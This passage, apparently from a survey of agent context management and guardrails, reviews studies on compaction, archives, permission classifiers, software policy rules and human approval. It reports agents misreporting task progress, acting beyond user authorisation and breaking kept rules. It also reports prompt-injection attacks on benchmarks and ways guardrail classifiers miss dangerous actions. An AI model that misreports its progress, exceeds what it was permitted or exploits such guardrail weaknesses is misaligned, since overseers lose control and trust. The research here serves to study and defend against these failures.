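The decline without CORPGEN, which Jaye and colleagues call catastrophic, is based on very few completed tasks. OpenAI's model completed two of 12 tasks in the smallest sessions and four of 46 in the largest, and the difference in rate could easily be due to chance. The time limit also left 30 minutes per task in the smallest sessions and less than eight in the largest, so an agent could complete a smaller share of tasks in the largest sessions without confusing one task with another.

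At full load, CORPGEN added 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points, or roughly two to four tasks. The paper's headline figure, a 3.5-fold improvement, comes from separate sessions for each type of application. In those sessions, UFO2 completed two of the 46 tasks on its own and seven with CORPGEN. Planning and context management raised the number from two to four, and extra planning tools added nothing. The other three came from stored demonstrations, records of successful tasks that the agent receives as examples when it meets a similar task. These examples can help an agent find the right menu in PowerPoint, but they don't keep its tasks apart.

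Jaye and colleagues don't test isolation or memory separately, so it's unknown how much of the gain comes from either. The total gain is also uncertain, because in another table for the same kind of session, UFO2 completes five tasks on its own, which would reduce CORPGEN's gain from five tasks to two.

### Masking old tool results

A harness can also shrink the history without working out which task each part belongs to. Tool results make up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of SWE-agent, a coding harness. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, therefore tested observation masking, which removes old tool results and keeps all the agent's reasoning and actions. At turn $t$, the agent sees the result $o_i$ of an earlier turn $i$ as

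$$o'_i = \begin{cases} \text{a short placeholder} & \text{if } i < t - M, \\ o_i & \text{if } i \geq t - M, \end{cases}$$

with $M$ set to 10. They compared this with a method that waits until 31 turns have accumulated, has a model summarise the oldest 21 together with any previous summary, and keeps the last ten in full.

The table shows the percentage of 500 real software bugs that each model fixed, with the average cost per bug in brackets.

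| Model | Full history | Masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0 ($1.12) | 15.0 ($0.55) | 16.0 ($0.50) |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 23.0 ($0.51) | 24.6 ($0.46) | 24.8 ($0.51) |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4 ($1.29) | 54.8 ($0.61) | 53.8 ($0.64) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8 ($0.41) | 35.6 ($0.18) | 36.0 ($0.24) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 40.4 ($0.56) | 36.4 ($0.24) | 31.4 ($0.25) |

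Masking cut costs by half or more in four of the five cases, and success rates mostly stayed within the margin of error. Gemini with reasoning lost four points with masking and nine with summaries. Lindenbauer and colleagues mark both losses as significant in their table, yet conclude that neither method significantly reduces success.

Summaries saved less money than masking in most cases. Writing the summaries accounted for up to 7% of the total cost, and some agents also took more turns with them. Gemini without reasoning averaged 52 turns with summaries and 44 with masking. Lindenbauer and colleagues suspect that a summary hides the signs of failure that would otherwise make an agent stop.

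The best window depends on the harness. In OpenHands, another coding harness, a window of ten turns greatly reduced performance, and masking matched summaries only after the researchers retuned it. OpenHands keeps failed attempts in the history, which may fill a short window. A combination that masks first and summarises only very long runs cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summaries alone, but this test covered only 50 bugs.

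Each of these runs had a single task. After more than ten turns on the complaints report, a ten-turn window would have removed all the bug fix's tool results, and the agent would have to reread files and rerun tests. The developer's ban would remain, because masking doesn't remove her messages. Everything the agent had written about the complaints would also remain, so masking doesn't eliminate that source of carry-over.

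### Letting the agent manage its own context

A fixed window drops old results whether or not they will matter later. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) let the agent choose which results to keep and give it information it normally lacks. When they asked four models to estimate the size of their own context, the typical error was between 43% and 84%.

Their system, VISTA, divides the history into numbered blocks and shows the agent a dashboard with the size, age and status of each block and the space remaining. To free space, the agent selects blocks and writes a short summary of them. The harness moves their exact text to a file and leaves the summary and the file's location in the context, so the agent can read the file later. If the context exceeds the limit, the harness disables all ordinary tools until the agent has made room.

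The files provide a way around the limits on summaries. Suppose a history has $N$ unrelated blocks of $k$ bits each, the context holds only $B$ bits, and the agent will later have to reproduce one randomly chosen block exactly. Xu and colleagues prove that without recovery

$$P(\text{correct}) \leq \frac{B}{Nk} + \frac{1}{k}.$$

With 100 blocks of 1,000 bits and room for 20,000 bits, an agent that relies on a summary has at most a 20.1% chance of succeeding, however good the summary is. An agent with an archive can always succeed by reading the right block, if its context has room for the list of files and one block.

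The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on three benchmarks. LOCA-Bench has 75 tasks with very long histories, BrowseComp-Plus tests research over many documents, and the GAIA tasks are shorter.

| Method | LOCA-Bench | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent loop | 22.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 |
| Masking old tool results | 28.0 | 38.0 | 61.8 |
| Automatic archive with recovery | 44.0 | 45.3 | 63.6 |
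| Claude Code | 42.7 | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| VISTA without dashboard | 37.3 | 50.0 | 68.5 |
| VISTA without recovery | 45.3 | 43.3 | 72.1 |
| VISTA | 50.7 | 58.0 | 73.3 |

Masking helped little here, raising the number of tasks solved on LOCA-Bench by four and making no clear difference on the other two benchmarks. Its good results on software bugs may therefore not carry over to work in which an early finding matters much later.

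VISTA more than doubled the basic loop's success rate on LOCA-Bench, but most of that gain came from an automatic archive, in which the agent doesn't choose what to store. The remaining difference is five tasks out of 75, which could be chance. The evidence for letting the agent manage the archive itself is stronger on BrowseComp-Plus, where VISTA beat the automatic archive by nearly 13 points.

The dashboard seems to make agents more selective. Over the 75 LOCA-Bench tasks, agents without it archived material 255 times and read it back 57 times, while agents with it archived 69 times and read back 105 times. VISTA also cost less per task, at $0.93, compared with $1.26 for the basic loop and $1.05 for Claude Code. When the context window is very small, the dashboard's text takes up space the agent needs. VISTA and the basic loop do about equally well when there is little material to manage.

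These benchmarks don't make an agent leave a task and return to it. An archive would suit tasks like that, since the agent could store the bug fix as one block and reopen it an hour later. But if the developer's ban is in that block and not in the agent's summary, the agent has no reason to open the block while it writes the report.

### Compaction that treats rules separately

*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) proposes sorting the lines of an agent's history by how much loss each can tolerate. Its method, TypeCompact, first uses a classifier to label every line as a constraint, a procedure, a belief, a preference or a past event. It gives more weight to possible constraints from the system prompt than to those from retrieved documents, so instructions on a web page are less likely to be preserved as rules.

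TypeCompact keeps constraints and procedures word for word. It divides the remaining space among the other lines, compressing beliefs and preferences and reducing past events to placeholders. A program then checks that every constraint is still there and restores any that are missing. The smallest safe length is therefore the combined length of all constraints and procedures,

$$B_{\min} = \sum_{i\,:\,\text{type}(i) \in \{C, P\}} |i|.$$

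If they take up 4,000 of 10,000 tokens, the method can cut the text in half but not to a quarter. If the target length is below the minimum, it should return a warning that compaction is unsafe.

The researchers tested TypeCompact on configuration files for coding agents from public software projects. When they halved the files, TypeCompact kept 100% of the constraints, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Claude Code's compaction prompt kept 53%. At a tenth of the original length, TypeCompact kept 80% and Claude kept 24%. After five rounds of halving, TypeCompact kept 96% and Claude kept 10%.

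TypeCompact's figures are less impressive than they look, because the score counts only the constraints that the classifier found, which the method keeps by design. In practice, the method depends on how many real constraints the classifier finds. GPT-5.4 mini found 88% of the constraints that a human had labelled, but only 62% of those phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". That rose to 90% when Zerhoudi and colleagues asked it whether removing a line could make some action unsafe.

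The results are also inconsistent. Five halvings leave about 3% of a text, yet TypeCompact supposedly kept more constraints at that length than at 10%. At 10% it kept less than half of the procedures, but the published algorithm should have stopped in that case. One reason may be that the researchers cut every output to the permitted length before scoring it. That would also have removed rules from the end of any Sonnet summary that was too long, so Sonnet's 53% may be too low.

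TypeCompact makes room for the lines it protects by deleting more of the others. At half length, it kept 50% of beliefs and 51% of preferences, whereas simply cutting off the end of the file kept 75% and 63%. In the invoice example, it would probably keep the ban on pushing to main but could easily drop "the test for customers abroad still fails", which is a belief or a past event. The method may therefore prevent a broken rule but cause state loss. The classifier needs about 0.7 to 0.9 seconds per line, though only once. Compaction then takes almost no time, whereas Sonnet needed 74 seconds.

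The wider framework, which also covers splitting and retrieving stored text, led to better behaviour than Sonnet's compaction in 200 medical scenarios. On τ-bench's retail tasks, agents using the framework passed more often than agents with the full policy in context. This fits the earlier finding that a rule restated after compaction can work better than one at the start of a long history.

### When earlier work narrows the search

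Even accurate, relevant notes on earlier work can do harm. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) gave teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents ten software design tasks, with or without material from a team that had already done the same task. Another copy of the model judged what share of the known design trade-offs each team discussed.

For a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can send, teams without extra material discussed 3% of the trade-offs. The earlier team's full transcript raised this to 59%, and a list of the options it had rejected raised it to 70%. For a program that manages applications on a Kubernetes cluster, the transcript lowered the share from 48% to 26%. Vigraham reports a correlation of −0.82 between the share teams covered without extra material and how much the material helped, and suggests running one trial without it to decide whether to add any.

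Most of this correlation comes from the rate limiter. Across the other nine tasks, the correlation between the starting score and the average effect of the five relevant kinds of material is only about −0.4, calculated from the published averages. Even this may be too strong, because a starting score that is low by chance makes the effect look larger. The rate limiter result is also doubtful, because Vigraham had to rename the task's trade-offs after they failed to match the agents' vocabulary, and an unrelated document raised its score by 36 points, more than the earlier team's design document did. The correlation also uses averages of 20 trials, and a single trial would be a much noisier guide.

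The more reliable result is that transcripts significantly reduced the range of options teams discussed on five of the ten tasks. This is a reason to withhold old work when agents start a new design. An agent returning to a half-finished bug fix has less need to reconsider its options, and may do better to keep to its earlier decisions. The study didn't measure whether the designs worked, so it doesn't show that the narrower discussions led to worse software.

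Chang and colleagues' results also suggest that hiding other work helps more when that work is in a distant part of the code. With routing, GLM-5.3 gained seven points after interruptions from distant parts of the code and none after interruptions from nearby parts. DeepSeek gained 14 points after distant interruptions and eight after nearby ones. If nearby work does leave the agent with reusable knowledge, hiding that work removes some of the benefit.

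### When an agent misreports its progress

In the Resumption Context Manager, a language model writes the record of progress, which helps only if it is accurate. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested how accurately agents report the stage of a task. They used the telecom tasks of τ²-bench and required agents to end every message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, partly done, or completed. A program determined the correct label by replaying the conversation and checking the state of the system.

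GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 reported the stage of their task correctly more than 90% of the time before acting and 87% to 89% of the time after finishing, but only 6% to 12% of the time in the middle of the task. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82% to 90% of the wrong mid-task labels named a stage before any change, and the rest were "completed". If these errors were stored in a record, an agent that read that it had changed nothing might repeat a change, and one that read "completed" might leave the task unfinished.

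Newer models made a different mistake. GPT-6 Astra's reports were all correct during the work, but only 48% were correct after completion, and the wrong ones all named an earlier stage. These figures ignore a formatting fault that made all its reports invalid under the strict rules. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also more accurate during the work than after it. Some of the errors after completion may come from the wording of the labels, because "completed" may not clearly describe a case in which the agent has correctly passed the customer to a human.

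Wang and colleagues also wrote 12 scripted scenarios in which they could request a report at any stage. In these scenarios, most failures during the work were missing reports or tool calls made in place of a report, and wrong labels were less common. Even stating the true stage in the context did not generally close the gap. The models may therefore have more information about their progress than their reports show.

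Unlike the four labels an agent can choose from for the harness, a note for later use can name the file the agent changed and the test that still fails. Nobody has measured whether agents are more accurate when they write a note than when they choose a label. The Resumption Context Manager reduces the risk from inaccurate notes by marking the agent's claims as claims and linking progress to its source, but it can't correct a mistake that no tool result reveals. In the failed Click session, for example, DeepSeek's own tests passed, so a record of them would have supported its mistake.

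## Trials of guardrails that check or block actions

Better notes and a cleaner history help an agent choose the right action, but the agent can still choose a wrong one. A developer who wants to keep an agent from pushing to the main branch can write the rule into the prompt, have a second model judge each action, have software refuse the command, or approve every command herself. All four methods stop some legitimate work along with the bad actions, and a change of task affects them differently.

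### Rules in the prompt

A rule in the prompt needs no extra software, but it works only if the model follows it. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) measured the benefits and drawbacks of such a rule. Their agents served customers with the help of a copy of Salesforce (a program for managing customer records) filled with invented data. In 240 questions, the customer asked for confidential information, such as another customer's phone number, internal sales figures or unpublished pricing rules, and the agent was supposed to refuse. The agents also did two ordinary customer-service tasks with 100 questions each.

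With the standard prompt, no model refused more than 2.9% of the confidential requests. The researchers then added guidelines telling the agent to decline requests for sensitive information. The table shows each model's refusal rate with the guidelines and the percentage-point change in its success on the ordinary tasks. Customers either asked everything in one message or spread their requests over a conversation.

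| Model | Refusals, one message | Change in success | Refusals, conversation | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 62.9% | 0.0 | 47.9% | −2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.5% | −0.4 | 28.8% | −1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% | −2.7 | 26.7% | −3.8 |
| o1 | 24.2% | −0.6 | 17.9% | +0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.2% | −5.7 | 21.3% | −3.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2% | +0.5 | 23.8% | −11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.7% | −0.1 | 7.9% | −5.3 |
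| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.9% | −0.4 | 2.9% | −0.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.7% | +1.9 | 1.7% | +6.1 |
| Average | 24.8% | −0.8 | 19.9% | −2.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that confidentiality clearly reduces task success. The evidence is thin when everything arrives in one message, where the average loss is under one percentage point. In conversations, the loss is 2.5 points from a starting level of about 20%. With 200 questions per model, a change of up to about eight points could be chance, so most individual results are weak evidence on their own. GPT-4o mini refused the most and had no loss of task success in the one-message test, so better compliance doesn't have to reduce task success much.

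The guidelines worked less well in conversations for seven of the nine models and equally well for the other two. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes less prominent as the agent concentrates on the conversation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the low refusal rates are probably out of date. In Chen's 2026 tests, no agent broke a rule that was still in its full context.

A rule in the system prompt still applies when the task changes, whereas compaction can delete a rule that the user typed. But the right response may change with the task. The benchmark's confidential questions about sales figures are the same ones it sets as ordinary work for employees. An agent that switches from serving a customer to serving a sales manager has to refuse these questions from the customer but answer them for the manager, so a rule that just forbids revealing sales figures would block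 the manager's work.

### Classifiers that judge requests and answers

A classifier used as a guardrail is a separate model that labels a request, an answer or an action as acceptable or not. The harness stops whatever it rejects. Most such classifiers are language models too, so irrelevant material in their input can affect their verdicts. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, tested five of them on 6,795 harmful requests. Each classifier judged every request once alone and once with five passages from Wikipedia attached. The passages were harmless and didn't alter what the user wanted, so the verdict should have stayed the same. The flip rate is the share of requests for which it changed:

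$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{g(x_i) \neq g(x_i + d_i)\},$$

where $g$ is the classifier's verdict, $x_i$ a request and $d_i$ the added passages.

On average, 10.9% of verdicts flipped. The rate ranged from 3% to 24% and was highest for Meta's Llama Guard 4. About 72% of the flips turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and the share of harmful requests that the classifiers missed rose by 7.3 percentage points. When the classifiers judged other models' answers instead of users' requests, 8.4% of verdicts flipped. Random word choice can't explain much of this, because the researchers ran the classifiers at the lowest randomness setting.

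The passages seem to make guardrails judge everything as safer. About 14% of verdicts on 1,569 harmless requests flipped, but only a third of those flips were for the worse, because many corrected a false alarm. One passage had nearly as much effect as ten, so length isn't the main cause. Randomly chosen passages also caused flips.

Two simple remedies had small effects. Asking GPT-oss-120B to reason more reduced its flip rate by about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 points on answers. Telling the classifiers to ignore the passages reduced flips in several cases. But when they judged requests, a larger share of the remaining flips were errors in four of the five.

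An agent's history contains far more text than five passages. If the harness gives all of it to the classifier, an hour of harmless work on customer complaints might make a risky command look safer than it is. She et al. didn't test agent histories, so this is a guess about how their result would carry over.

### Automatic permission decisions in Claude Code

Anthropic avoids part of this problem by withholding most of the history from the classifier that decides whether actions with real potential for damage may go ahead in Claude Code's auto mode. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. In the first, the classifier gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the same model reviews it again, this time reasoning before deciding. In both stages, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's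 explanations or the tool results.

The table gives the error rates on three sets of actions: real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and actions that Anthropic generated.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000) | Unauthorised actions missed (52) | Data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
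| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% figure comes from nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block, if errors are independent. Anthropic reduces the disruption by telling the agent why an action was blocked, and the agent usually finds another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks the user.

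In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission for it. One user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code. This is a form of carry-over inside the guardrail. If the developer approves one push during the bug fix, the classifier may count that approval in favour of a different push during the complaints report. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

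Anthropic also tried giving the classifier different parts of the history. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made it worse at catching unauthorised actions, which fits She and colleagues' finding about extra material. With only the tool calls, and without the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest unauthorised actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. It needs the user's messages to determine what the task allows, even though old messages can also contain outdated consent.

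A similar problem arises when the main agent delegates a task to a subagent. The subagent receives the main agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so any task looks as if the user authorised it. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the instruction with the user's own words.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous requests, found that auto mode missed 81.0% of unauthorised actions and blocked 19.8% of authorised ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The result differs from Anthropic's 17% partly because the test used harder cases, in which the limits of the user's permission were unclear. Requests such as "now finish the invoice date" often leave those limits unclear.

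### Permission rules enforced by software

A permission rule doesn't depend on a model's judgement at the moment of action. AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a rule language in which each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and a response if the condition holds. For the invoice project, the event would be a command about to run, the condition would be that the command pushes to the main branch, and the response would be to stop it or ask the developer.

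The clearest trial tested rules on an agent that controls a robot arm. One rule stopped the arm from pouring liquid unless the target was on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. With the rules, the agent carried out no hazardous instructions in any of the ten categories tested, compared with up to 79% in a category without them. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

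In AgentSpec's tests on code, the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The paper's claim is that they caught over 90% of risky programs, but the figure reaches 91% only without two categories in which the agent's code lacked the intended fault. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of the 333 run because they were harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks that the test programs contained, so the rules would probably catch less when the risks weren't described in advance.

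Writing rules automatically saves labour but can make them too broad. For example, OpenAI's o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring liquids into a rule that banned all pouring, including watering plants.

Software rules still apply after the task changes, the agent's context is compacted or a new session starts, but they can fail when the setting changes. For example, a rule that checks for the word "main" doesn't protect a shared code branch named "trunk".

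*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change as the agent works. A Progent policy lists the tool calls an agent may make, with limits on their inputs, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes after each tool result. Suppose the user asks the agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. If the instructions are to post a summary on Slack, the model proposes adding permission to read recent messages and post there.

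A program that solves logical formulas then compares the sets of calls that the old policy $P$ and the new policy $P'$ allow. If

$$\text{Allowed}(P') \subseteq \text{Allowed}(P),$$

the new policy only removes permissions, and it takes effect at once. If it adds permissions, somebody has to approve it, or a setting chosen in advance decides. The agent's powers therefore can't grow unnoticed, even if the model that writes the policy makes a mistake.

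Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in emails and web pages tries to divert the agent from its task. The planted instructions succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and 1.0% with it, and the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the researchers automatically approved every expansion of the agent's limits, which they regard as the worst case. Still, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that updates based on tool results may loosen the limits by mistake, and that handwritten policies are prone to error.

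### Approval by a person

People can also approve each action themselves. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, when auto mode launched, Claude Code's default mode asked for approval before every file write and shell command. The developer can't start a long job and leave it unattended, but she knows which task she gave the agent, while a classifier has to infer it.

That advantage may matter little in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in an artificial project. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

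Having people check what the classifier lets through would hardly have helped. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, so the two together would have caught 89.6% of all the dangerous commands. The testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate didn't change. Human approval is therefore likely to be weakest in long sessions with several tasks, where the approver most needs to check which task a command belongs to.

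Anthropic ran this trial on its own product, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode blocked, so the comparison covers only how often each let dangerous commands through. The difference is so large that it would probably hold for clearly dangerous commands despite these objections, though a developer protecting her own company's code might still do much better than 13.6%.

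Approval may work better if people see fewer requests. In one of Progent's settings, a person reviewed the initial policy and every proposed expansion, instead of each action. No attack succeeded, and only 6% of policy updates were expansions. Each run had a single task. An agent that alternates between tasks would probably need more approvals, because each return to a task with wider permissions expands the policy.

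### Fixed rules or a policy for each task

An email agent may need to send messages while it answers a customer, but it has no reason to send any while it summarises an inbox. In simplified notation, the two policies could be

$$P_{\text{summary}} = \text{read}^{*}, \qquad P_{\text{reply}} = \text{read}^{+} \cdot \text{send}(\text{to} = \text{customer}).$$

The star permits any number of reads, including none. The plus requires at least one, and the dot allows the next action only afterwards. The guardrail has to apply the right policy for the current task. If it applies the policy for answering a customer when the user has asked for a summary, it lets an unwanted email out. The reverse error blocks a reply that the user asked for.

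In a hypothetical workload of 100 replies and 100 summaries, the agent wrongly tries to send an email in two of the summaries, and a task-specific guardrail misidentifies the task 5% of the time.

| Policy | Replies blocked | Unwanted emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Always allow sending | 0 | 2 |
| Never allow sending | 100 | 0 |
| By task, errors unrelated to the agent's | 5 | 0.1 |
| By task, wrong whenever the agent is | 5 | 2 |

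The third row shows why task-specific rules are attractive, and the last row shows when they fail. If an ambiguous message leads both the agent and the guardrail to misclassify the current task as answering customers, the guardrail allows emails it should block. It therefore helps to identify the task from something other than the agent's own account, such as the user's latest message or a choice the user makes in the software.

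In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue that a general-purpose agent needs a new policy for each task. In their system, Conseca, a language model writes the policy from the user's request and from information the developer has marked as trustworthy, such as the list of colleagues' addresses. The model never reads incoming emails, so their contents can't influence the policy. Ordinary software then enforces it. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model wrote a policy that allowed sending only to work addresses, forbade deletion, and gave a reason for each rule.

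One trial compared Conseca with two fixed policies on 20 computer tasks, such as backing up important files, with five attempts at each. It also included a planted email from an employee asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security problems. The agent should forward them if the user has asked it to follow the instructions in urgent emails, but not if the user only wants the inbox sorted.

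| Policy | Tasks completed, of 20 | Blocked forwarding when inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allows everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

With Conseca, the agent completed nearly as many tasks as with the permissive policy, and Conseca blocked forwarding in every task except the one that called for it. A fixed rule that always allows or always blocks forwarding must be wrong for one of the two requests. But the fixed policies in this comparison were extreme. Every task required some change to the files or mailboxes, so the agent couldn't complete any under a ban on all changes. The trial doesn't show how Conseca compares with the more moderate policy a sensible administrator would write, such as one that allows forwarding within the company and requires the user's approval for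 anything else.

Developers can also write rules for different tasks in advance. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) proposes static policies with separate rules for the different purposes a user might have for calling the same function. This avoids generating a policy during the task, but developers must foresee the purposes, and the software must still recognise which one applies.

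The newest comparison, by Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Sapien*, concerns how detailed a task-specific policy should be. The simpler policy is a list of tools the agent may use for the task. In the more detailed policy, the permitted actions depend on what the agent has already done and found. For the request "refund the person who sent me money last week", the simpler policy would allow the payment tool with any recipient and any amount. The more detailed policy requires the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then allows it to pay only a sender and an amount from that list.

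In the security test, an attack counted as ruled out if the policy allowed no sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal, even with the attacker in complete control of the agent. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies ruled out 93% to 95% of the attacks, depending on the model, and the tool lists ruled out 83% to 87%. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks in realistic applications, the attacks misused tools that the task itself needed. A tool list can't stop a wrong payment, for example, when the task requires some payment. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of these attacks and the tool lists ruled out 32.4%.

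On average, Sapien only slightly reduced success on legitimate tasks. An agent using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than an agent with no policy. On 20 of the Toolathlon tasks, four models succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien instead of 548, mostly because a model had to write the policy first.

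A wrongful block could keep an agent from finishing its task. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of blocks within one retry, but on AgentDojo they went on to take an allowed action after only 17 of 54 blocks, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a block failed. The blocked action was usually the change the user had asked for, such as a payment, and the agent had no other way to make it. Some policies were wrong because the model wrote them before seeing the data. One required the name "London Luxury Hotel" from the user's request, while the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury".

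The tool lists also left out permissions that tasks needed. In one task, the agent had to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email. The model left out permission to send email because the user hadn't mentioned sending any, but the to-do list included sending a reply, so the task failed. Sapien waited until the agent had read the to-do list, then allowed a reply only to its sender. This works when the user has chosen to let the to-do list determine what the agent may do, but anyone who can edit that list can then also influence the policy.

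AgentDojo, Toolathlon and the Conseca trial give an agent one task per run, so none of them measures how well a guardrail works when the agent switches tasks. Sapien writes its policy from the user's request and the tool descriptions. If it wrote a new policy for "now finish the invoice date", that request wouldn't include the developer's ban, given an hour earlier, on pushing to the main branch. The Sapien paper acknowledges that vague requests produce broad policies. To keep the ban, the harness would have to store it with the task and give it to the policy writer each time the agent returned to that task.

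A stored task record, like the one in the Resumption Context Manager, could supply that information, but the guardrail would still need a rule for when the router is unsure which task a message belongs to. The router can fall back on the full history in that case, but the guardrail has no neutral default. Allowing every action that either task permits would let the agent send email during a summary, while allowing only the actions that both permit would prevent it from answering the customer.

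Fixed rules avoid the problem because they don't depend on the task, so they suit actions that no task should include. Several systems combine fixed rules with task-dependent checks. Progent checks general rules first, and no task-specific policy can override them. Claude Code's harness applies the user's own prohibitions before Anthropic's classifier runs, and the classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside the company. The developer's ban on pushing to the main branch should be a fixed rule because it applies to both the bug fix and the report. On the rare occasions when she wants a direct push, she can make it herself. Permission to send email depends on the task, so a guardrail for email can only be as good as its information about what the user currently wants done.

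## What logs, incidents and surveys of deployed agents show

In most trials of guardrails, an agent gets all its instructions at the start of a single task, but developers at work add instructions as they go, and many of these exist only in the conversation. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from public software projects whose developers agreed to have them logged. About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Salle and colleagues took 44 of these sessions in which the harness had compacted the context by summarizing it, and checked which of the user's instructions were still in the next summary.

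### Instructions that summaries keep and lose

Claude Sonnet 5 first listed the 269 constraints that users had stated before the compaction and that still applied. They included details of what to build and rules about how to work. The model then read only the summary and judged whether it would still convey each constraint to an agent working from it.

The summaries kept about 81%, or 75.5% according to a stricter second judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. Wang and colleagues measured only 17% retention, but they mostly tested open-weight models and had added their rules to the histories afterwards.

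Summaries dropped some types of constraint more often than others. They dropped 6.2% of feature requirements, such as a warning the program should show, but 35.9% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 36.8% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a certain file alone. There were only 39 process instructions, so their true rate of loss could be anywhere from about 23% to 52%. The range for feature requirements is about 3% to 13%, so the difference between the two is probably real, even if the sixfold ratio is imprecise.

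A finished product preserves feature requirements because it contains the features. Suppose the developer asks for a time zone next to the invoice date, forbids changes to the payment code, and wants to approve any change to the tests. Once the assistant has added the time zone, it can find that code on disk even if the summary omits the request. But the files don't show that she forbade changes to the payment code or that the assistant has to ask before it edits a test.

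This explains why losing a feature requirement does less harm, but not why summaries lose fewer of these requirements, because the judge never saw the files. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue. It needs to know what to build, but it can continue without knowing what to leave alone. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of compaction in web research, coding and office tasks, adds that a summary can contain the right facts but omit which ones the agent has yet to verify.

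### Whether agents break the rules they lose

Salle and colleagues also checked what agents did after the compaction. Half of the dropped constraints never came up again. Of those that did, agents broke 7 of 24 (29%), compared with 26 of 137 (19%) for constraints the summary had kept. This difference could be due to chance.

Most of the violations therefore involved constraints that were still in the summary. If agents had broken the dropped constraints only as often as the kept ones, there would have been about 31 violations instead of 33, so better summaries alone would have prevented few of them. In Chen's experiment, by contrast, agents never broke a rule that the summary kept, but Chen tested only prohibitions. In the real sessions, 10 of the 26 violations of kept constraints involved feature requirements, which an agent can violate by writing faulty code.

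The same study measured rule loss in ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The agent may run the original but not read its source code. Three rules forbid it from copying the original, using the internet, or submitting anything but its own implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message, and the prompt for writing summaries says to include constraints that should persist.

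| Model | Rules missing per summary, of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 | Runs with a violation | Violation came before any compaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% | 11 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% | 12 | 10 |

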